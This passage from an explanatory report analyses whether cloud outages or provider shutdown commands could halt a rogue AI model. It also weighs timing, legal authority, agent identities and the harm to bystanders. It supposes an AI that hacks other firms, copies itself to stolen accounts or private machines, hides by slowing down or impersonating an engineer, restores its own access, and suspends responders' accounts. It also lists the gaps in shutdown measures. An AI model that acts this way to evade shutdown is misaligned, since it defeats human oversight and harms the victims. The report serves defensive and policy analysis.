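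Gradual copying involves a different compromise, because it limits the spread of a bad change but delays every change. If Google divided its regions into *k* equal groups and waited *w* minutes between them, a change would reach the last group after (*k* − 1) × *w* minutes. With made-up values of five groups and 30 minutes, that is two hours. In June 2025, Google's engineers found the cause of the outage within 10 minutes. If they had been able to stop the copying then, the blank record would have reached only the first group, or a fifth of the regions.

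Correct orders would spread just as slowly as mistaken ones. If an administrator used the same system to set a dangerous customer's quota to zero, the customer could keep running workloads in the last group of regions for two hours. Google could create a faster route for emergencies, but a mistake sent that way would again reach every region at once.

Google made two other promises that would mostly help people trying to send commands to its cloud. It said it would keep its monitoring and communication systems working when its main cloud is down, which would have spared customers the hour they waited for a notice on the status page. It also said it would add the random delays between restarts that were missing in June 2025, which would help the control plane recover and accept a deletion order sooner.

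### Safer settings at Microsoft and Cloudflare

The settings that brought down Azure Front Door in October 2025 had passed every health check because they caused the crash only after the checks were done. Tiwari and colleagues explain that Microsoft changed the software to finish processing new settings before a check can pass. A similar fault should now spread no further than the first few sites. Microsoft also planned to test each set of settings in a separate process before loading it into the processes that carry users' traffic, and to shorten the reload that had taken four and a half hours.

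These changes make it harder for a bad setting, accidental or deliberate, to disconnect applications worldwide. A customer can still remove its own route, although extra checks may slow the removal. Microsoft had already dealt with part of its identity risk in 2021 by adding Entra's backup authentication system.

In December 2025, after large outages on November 18 and December 5, Cloudflare announced a program called *Code Orange: Fail Small*. Until then, it had released new software gradually but sent settings changes to its whole network within seconds. It planned to release settings changes gradually too, and to make its traffic software fall back to a safe state when it receives a bad file. Cloudflare also planned to remove circular dependencies, such as customers needing a working Cloudflare service to log in and route their traffic around a Cloudflare outage.

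Cloudflare's *Fail Small* program then contributed to an outage in February 2026. Cloudflare said the automated clean-up behind the outage was meant to replace a manual process as part of the program. The automation carried out a mistaken deletion faster than a person would have, although automation is supposed to prevent human errors.

For an AI service behind Cloudflare, the program makes an accidental disconnection less likely, but it does not directly affect the servers that run the model.

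### Clouds with fewer shared services

Providers can remove a shared dependency more thoroughly by building a second cloud that does not use it, as AWS did with its European Sovereign Cloud. In Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026), an AWS-sponsored presentation, AWS's Mustafa Isik lists the ability to keep working through disruptions as one of the engineering requirements for sovereignty.

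If the company put a third copy of its model there, an outage in Northern Virginia should not affect that copy. Withdrawing permissions or suspending the account in the commercial partition would not affect it either. To stop it, the engineers would need a separate login, or AWS would have to suspend a separate account. Separation therefore weakens both ways of halting the model, unless the people giving the order know about the copies in both clouds and have authority over both.

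The European cloud also has its own central services. It opened with a single region, in Brandenburg, Germany, so a failure there could affect all its customers, even though it would not spread to the rest of AWS.

Google and Microsoft sell versions of their clouds that can run in a customer's building with no connection to the provider. Google calls its version air-gapped, and Microsoft offers disconnected operations for Azure Local. In both, the control plane runs on the customer's site, so an outage at the provider cannot affect the system and the provider cannot send it commands over the network. Halting a workload there would require the customer's cooperation or physical access.

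On December 2, 2026, Amazon announced that customers could run Anthropic's Claude models in their own data centers. The models run on AWS AI Factories, which are sets of AI chips, storage and networking reserved for one customer or a group that customer chooses. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026), the Turkish bank Akbank and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras are among the interested organizations.

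These systems are on the customer's premises but are not necessarily disconnected. The customer provides the space and electricity, while AWS deploys and operates the equipment, so AWS might still be able to shut it down by command. An outage in an AWS region could also affect the equipment if it relies on services there. The customer can shut it down without any cloud service by switching off the power.

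Amazon says its staff have no access to the machines' AI chips while they are in use, and that Anthropic cannot see what customers send to the models. This protects confidential data, but it makes it harder for either company to notice dangerous use and decide to stop it. Microsoft had a similar problem when it investigated the Israeli military's use of Azure without reading the stored files.

### Why some centralization persists

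Some data must be consistent across regions. Google's incident report says there is a business need to copy certain data almost instantly, and gives quota settings as an example. If a customer's limit were lowered in Oregon but not in Ireland, the customer could get around it by moving work to Ireland.

Permissions have the same requirement, and two independent control planes could accept conflicting changes. Suppose Oregon and Northern Virginia both accepted changes during a network break, and one engineer withdrew the model's access while another extended it. When the connection returned, AWS would need a rule for choosing between the two changes. Accelerated recovery avoids this conflict by letting only one region accept DNS changes at a time, but it can leave some changes stranded.

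AWS likely keeps the IAM control plane in one region partly because rebuilding a system that every AWS operation relies on is risky. A mistake in moving it to several regions could cause a worse failure than the one the move was meant to prevent. Google's sign-in outage in December 2020 began with a half-finished move to a new storage allocation system. The need for agreement does not fully explain AWS's choice, because Google has the same need and its control plane for permissions can survive the loss of any one region.

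Old software also keeps some central dependencies in place. Programs written years ago would break if AWS withdrew the global addresses and bucket names they contain. For temporary credentials, AWS kept the old address and changed which region handles its requests, so existing programs benefited automatically. It could not do the same for bucket names, because customers have to create a new bucket and move their files to get a regional name. Customers who see no urgent reason to do this will keep the old dependency.

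AWS also has less reason to duplicate a control plane if its customers can manage without it for a few hours. AWS re:Post advises them to create load balancers, buckets and emergency users before an outage. This protects workloads that should keep running, but it is less useful to someone with an urgent, unexpected need to withdraw a permission.

Many customers also want central control. AWS kept permission changes in Identity Center's primary region so that companies could manage everything from one place. When an employee leaves, an administrator can remove that person's access to every account with one change, instead of repeating it in each region and perhaps missing one. The engineers would want the same if they had to withdraw the model's access in Oregon and Ireland at once.

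## The case for and against using shared services to halt an AI system

Suppose the company's model, running in Oregon and Ireland, starts breaking into other firms' computers, and its engineers cannot get it to stop. Halting it, either by outage or by command, would require several things to be true at once.

| Premise | Halt by outage | Halt by command |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Every copy of the model needs the service | Every copy belongs to an account that the order covers |
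| Timing | The copies stop soon after the service fails | The copies stop soon after someone gives the order |
| Authority | Someone may disable a service that other customers use | Someone may suspend the account or delete its servers |
| Confinement | Other customers can bear the outage | The order affects only the model |
| No escape | The model cannot run anywhere that does without the service | The model cannot run under an account that the order misses |
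| Control | The outage can last as long as necessary and then end safely | The order stays in force, and AWS can undo it if it was a mistake |

A plan that depends on six premises can be poor even if each premise looks likely. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be only a 26% chance that all six were true (0.8⁶). In practice, the premises are linked. For example, a model that has prepared for an outage has probably also prepared to move.

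### Whether the model needs the service

One apparent advantage of an outage is that the people ordering it don't need to know which account the AI is using, whereas a shutdown command has to name an account, a server or an identity. If the model had copied itself into accounts that nobody had linked to the company, disabling a service that all customers use might stop those copies too.

Engineers can inspect their own servers and test what happens when the identity service is unavailable, but they cannot check what an undiscovered copy of the AI system depends on. Such a copy might keep its files on a local disk and need no cloud credentials. Once they have found it, they could usually have its server deleted instead of causing an outage. An outage is therefore either a fallback for known copies that commands have failed to stop, or an attempt to stop unknown copies without knowing whether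 they need the service.

Timing is also harder to guarantee. Let *d* be the time between the first sign of trouble and the decision to act, *e* the time the action then takes to stop the model, and *c* the time the model needs, from the same first sign, to get a working copy running elsewhere. The halt comes soon enough only if:

*d* + *e* < *c*

*e* may be a few minutes for a command. For an identity service outage, it could be six hours on an AWS server, or months for a model that runs alone on local data.

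The decision itself may take longer than either. If *d* is a week, it hardly matters whether *e* is five minutes or six hours. RAND, an American research organization, ran an exercise with participants acting as the US National Security Council during a worldwide cyberattack. According to RAND, about a week passed in the game before they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The designers chose that delay, so it doesn't measure how long the discovery would take in practice. But RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need.

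### Policy proposals and the authority to act

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that cloud companies act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks do in preventing money laundering. The companies would keep records on customers who use very large amounts of computing, verify who they are, and check roughly what they are running. If a customer broke the rules, the cloud company could slow that customer's access, reduce their computing, turn off the workload of concern or cut them off completely.

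These are all halts by command, and none requires an outage of a shared service. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as "highly feasible" because providers control the hardware and already do this widely. They presumably assume that the provider's own management systems are working.

The legal authority to halt a workload was much narrower than the technical ability. According to Heim and colleagues, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 and the rules proposed under it let the US government require a provider to block an account or a whole jurisdiction, but this applied only to foreign customers with a pattern of malicious cyber activity. The order and proposed rules did not explicitly let the government stop a foreign customer from training a model that might do harm later, and they did not cover models developed in the United States. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

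California came close to requiring AI companies to have an off switch. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a covered model, meaning one that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would also have had to set out in advance the conditions for a full shutdown, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. The bill passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

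The bill put a second duty on operators of computing clusters, which could have included AWS. If a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to promptly shut down any resources used to train or run that customer's models, according to the law firm Foley. An analysis for the California Assembly grouped this duty with "know your customer" checks and listed the state's attorney general as the enforcer.

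Both duties required a result but let the company choose the method. The most natural way for an operator to comply would have been to stop the customer's servers, which requires a working control plane. During the October 2025 outage, expired leases might have kept AWS from doing this promptly in Northern Virginia. A regulator enforcing such a duty would have had good reason to ask for a demonstration with the control plane switched off.

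California later enacted a different law on large AI developers, SB 53 (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). It relies on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents, and does not repeat the shutdown duties. Experts were not hopeful about stronger federal measures at the time. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, RAND asked 24 US specialists in early 2025 about 11 kinds of legal and policy measures, and they expressed limited optimism about most of them.

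RAND has also studied much more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers how the United States could act alone and at short notice, anywhere in the world, against an AI that threatened humanity. The options are electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a global internet shutdown, and specialized AI tools that would hunt the rogue AI.

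One way to shut down the internet would be to disrupt DNS, a shared service. However, Vermeer considers the whole internet rather than one provider's cloud, and leaves out more local options such as cutting the power to data centers. Vermeer concludes that a shutdown could slow the AI's spread but would severely disrupt society. It would also be unlikely to work completely, because the internet has so many alternative routes. A single cloud has fewer alternatives, so an outage there might be more complete, but it would affect only the copies of the AI in that cloud.

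The model's owner and AWS have the clearest authority over the model in Oregon and Ireland. The owner can delete its own servers, and AWS can rely on contract terms like the one that let it suspend Parler immediately. Disabling the identity service would be much harder to justify under a contract with one customer, because it would break AWS's commitments to all its other customers.

A provider may also be reluctant to act against itself. Heim and colleagues note that the most advanced AI work takes place at the largest cloud companies or in close partnership with them. They argue that a company should not be able to avoid oversight by describing its own AI work as internal use.

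### Hospitals, payments and other customers

The most serious objection to a deliberate outage is the harm to people who have nothing to do with the AI. If the identity service in Ireland failed, a hospital using that region might be unable to open patient records, and a payment company might have to turn customers away.

One reply is that such organizations should already be able to get through an outage, and many can, at least for a few hours, if they have stored credentials and spare capacity. But the same preparations would protect the model. A deliberate outage does the most damage to customers who haven't prepared, and an AI that expected an attempt to stop it might be among the best prepared.

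Another reply is that the harm would be worth it to prevent a catastrophe. This depends on how much the outage adds to the commands that responders could give anyway. Let *H* be the harm the AI would do, *C* the harm the outage would do to everyone else, and Δ*p* the amount by which the outage raises the chance of stopping the AI. The outage is worth its cost only if:

Δ*p* × *H* > *C*

Suppose, hypothetically, that suspending accounts and deleting servers has a 90% chance of stopping the AI, and that an outage would raise it to 92%. The outage would be justified only if the AI threatened more than 50 times as much harm as the outage itself would cause. If those commands had only a 10% chance and an outage raised it to 40%, the threshold would fall to 3.3 times. An outage is therefore easier to defend after commands have failed than as a first step.

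Commands can hurt bystanders too. If a hospital used the company's model to decide which patients to see first, the hospital would lose that tool when the account was suspended. Heim and colleagues mention that an attack on a widely used model could shut down dozens of critical services across a country, and a justified shutdown could have the same effect. Hospitals could reduce the risk by arranging a substitute model from another company, though it would have to run in a different account and preferably a different cloud.

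The company could avoid some of the damage if AWS could stop one model and leave the rest of the account alone. The company can do this itself if it knows which servers run the model. A provider such as AWS can probably tell from billing records, power use and network traffic that a customer is training or running a large model, but not which one. Heim and colleagues therefore judged it "currently not possible" to cut off a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

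They suggest that secure areas built into chips might eventually let customers prove facts about a model without revealing the rest. That would help with a cooperative company, but it would help little if the AI had taken control of the account and no longer let the company prove anything.

### Singling out an agent by its identity

An agent can be even harder to single out than a model. *When AI Agents Call AWS, Who Does AWS Think They Are?* (Ellin, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent to list their S3 buckets. AWS's log records a name like "agentcore-bot" instead of the person's name. If the engineers blocked that name because of one harmful request, they might block everyone using the agent.

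The separate identities that AWS previewed in IAM for Agents could avoid this. According to KBY Technologies, AWS says an agent should have "no more access than the person it's working for". Neha Rungta, a director of applied science in AWS's identity group, said, "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions" (quoted in Albertson, *Agents at the center*, 2026). CBINEWS's *当 Agent 成为云端“头号客户”， AWS全栈向智能体原生涅槃* (2026) reports that AWS automatically records everything an agent does in an audit log. The log could help engineers trace a break-in to one agent.

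AWS has not explained how the system works or how quickly it would cut an agent off. A similar arrangement gives some idea. Le Fil IA's *Contrôler l'accès des agents IA avec Okta Cross App Access* (2026), an article written by AI agents, describes a test that combined Okta's sign-in service with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which runs agents:

1. A person signs in, and the software around the agent asks Okta for permission to act for that person.
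2. Okta checks that the agent is active, that the person is assigned to it, and that an administrator has approved its connection to the application it wants to use.
3. If so, Okta issues a grant that works once and expires after five minutes.
4. AgentCore exchanges the grant for an access token that names both the person and the agent. The token also lasts five minutes, and the agent's own code never sees it.

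When the testers withdrew a person's assignment to the agent, Okta refused new requests within about a second, and existing tokens expired in less than five minutes. This halt is very selective, because other people could presumably keep using the same agent. The extra checks added about 0.6 seconds to a request that took about 30 seconds.

But the short time limits create a new shared dependency. If Okta failed, every agent set up this way would probably lose access within about five minutes, whatever region it ran in. Both commands and outages would stop these agents faster, and an accidental Okta outage would do more damage to everyone relying on them.

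Agent identities would be much less useful if the AI acted as someone else. If the company's model obtained an engineer's login, AWS's log would record the break-ins as the engineer's, and withdrawing the agent's identity would leave the login working. The company would have to revoke the engineer's access as well, possibly while that engineer was trying to stop the model. Agents can send requests far faster than a person can type, so unusual speed might reveal the AI, but it could slow down to stay hidden.

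There are other gaps:

- An agent that runs under a role with broad permissions keeps all of them, whatever its identity is called. KBY Technologies warns that separate identities help only if the permissions behind them are narrow.
- An agent may have started sub-agents with credentials of their own. It is unclear whether withdrawing the parent's access would also withdraw theirs.
- A copy of the model on another provider's servers might never use an AWS identity.
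- Withdrawing an agent's access would leave the company's model running on its rented servers, where it could use anything that did not need AWS's permission.

AWS also previewed Greenlight, which checks an agent's actions against fixed rules outside the model. In an example from CBINEWS, a customer persuades an agent to pay a $201 refund, and Greenlight blocks it because the company's limit is $200. A rule like this works even before anyone suspects the agent, but it cannot block actions that do not pass through Greenlight.

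### Copies elsewhere

Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centers, and that a rogue AI might copy itself to any server it could reach before people could respond. Copies could end up with another cloud provider, in stolen accounts or on private hardware.

An AWS outage would affect copies of the AI system in stolen AWS accounts if they needed the failed service, but it would not directly affect copies elsewhere. Shutdown commands would have to go to each provider separately, and none could reach a copy on a disconnected private machine. The authorities would have to find that machine and seize it or cut its power.

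Heim and colleagues want providers to use standard reporting so that developers cannot avoid the rules by splitting their work among several clouds. They also want many countries to take part, because developers might otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. Shared records could also help track down a runaway model, but the proposal concentrates on customers with enough hardware to train such a model.

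Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ calculations needs around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. A model whose files take up one terabyte would just fit in the memory of eight H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each, or 1,128 in total. The training run uses 7,500 times as many chips, and a customer renting only eight would not stand out.

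A halt that misses a few copies can still be worthwhile. If the model ran on 1,000 machines in the company's account and on three elsewhere, suspending the account would remove 99.7% of its computing power. This might be enough against an AI that was attacking thousands of firms at once, because the remaining copies could continue only a small part of the attack. Suspending the account would be much less reassuring if one copy could do the worst damage alone.

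### Keeping the model stopped

A suspension can stay in force for months without harming other customers, whereas an outage does more harm the longer it lasts. When the outage ends, the model regains access along with everyone else.

A deliberate outage would therefore only pause the AI, and responders would have to find and delete its copies during that pause. The outage might also disable the tools they need to do this. AWS's engineers lost their live monitoring in December 2021, and GitLab could not open a support case with Google in June 2025. Vermeer raises the same problem about electromagnetic pulses, which would have to hurt the AI more than they hurt people's ability to fight it. Otherwise, an AI with shielded machines or backups could emerge from the attack in a stronger position.

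Responders can prepare for the outage by sending their delete orders first and by keeping a server list and communications outside the cloud. AWS could also keep a separate way for its own staff to reach the machines. But if that route worked well enough to stop the model's servers, responders who knew which servers to stop would have little need for the outage.

Restarting a shared service is also risky. In October 2025, EC2's recovery took longer than the DNS fault, and a deliberate outage of several days would let many more credentials and leases expire. AWS could plan to readmit customers gradually, with hospitals first. If it readmitted them in ten equal groups an hour apart, the last group would wait nine hours longer than the first. A gradual restart would also give responders a chance to keep suspicious accounts offline.

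Commands are easier to limit but not always easy to undo, as Railway found after Google reversed the company's suspension. A mistaken suspension that preserves the disks does less lasting harm than a mistaken deletion. But it also preserves the model's files, so the provider has to make sure nobody can copy or run them while investigators decide what to do.

### Who else could use the switch

A switch that can halt an AI could also halt a hospital's computer systems. An intruder who gained control of it could cause the kind of outage that providers work hard to prevent. An AI might also use it against the people trying to stop it, perhaps by suspending their accounts before they could act.

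Providers can already suspend any account, so a law requiring them to do so in an emergency would not create a new power. It could still add to the danger by giving more people access to that power or connecting it to government systems. Heim and colleagues think good security at the provider and the customer can protect AI workloads from most opportunistic attackers, but is almost certainly inadequate against state-backed expert groups. Those groups would presumably also target an emergency switch.

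The chance of misuse raises the bar for building a switch that works by outage. Let *r* be the yearly chance that someone needs to use it against an AI, and *q* the yearly chance that someone misuses it and causes the same harm, *C*, to other customers. The switch is worth having only if:

*r* × Δ*p* × *H* > (*r* + *q*) × *C*

In the earlier example where an outage raised the chance of success from 10% to 40%, the AI had to threaten 3.3 times as much harm as the outage to justify it. If misuse is as likely as a real emergency, the figure doubles to 6.7. If misuse is ten times as likely, it rises to about 37. A switch that can suspend only one account at a time is easier to justify, because *C* is much smaller for each misuse.

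Providers could require two people in different organizations to approve each order, limit how many accounts an order can cover, and avoid connecting the switch to networks that AI agents help to run. But each extra approval takes time, which increases *d* and gives the model longer to move.

Keeping AI away from the controls may become harder as more companies use it to manage their clouds. Albertson describes AWS's plans for a time when agents will deploy and operate infrastructure by themselves. Continuum, the AWS service that looks for unknown agents, uses frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, according to KBY Technologies. If someone needed to halt one of those models, its reports about which agents were running might not be trustworthy. Rungta's rule about permissions would also have to apply to agents that do administrative work, because an agent that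 could edit permissions might restore its own access after engineers withdrew it.
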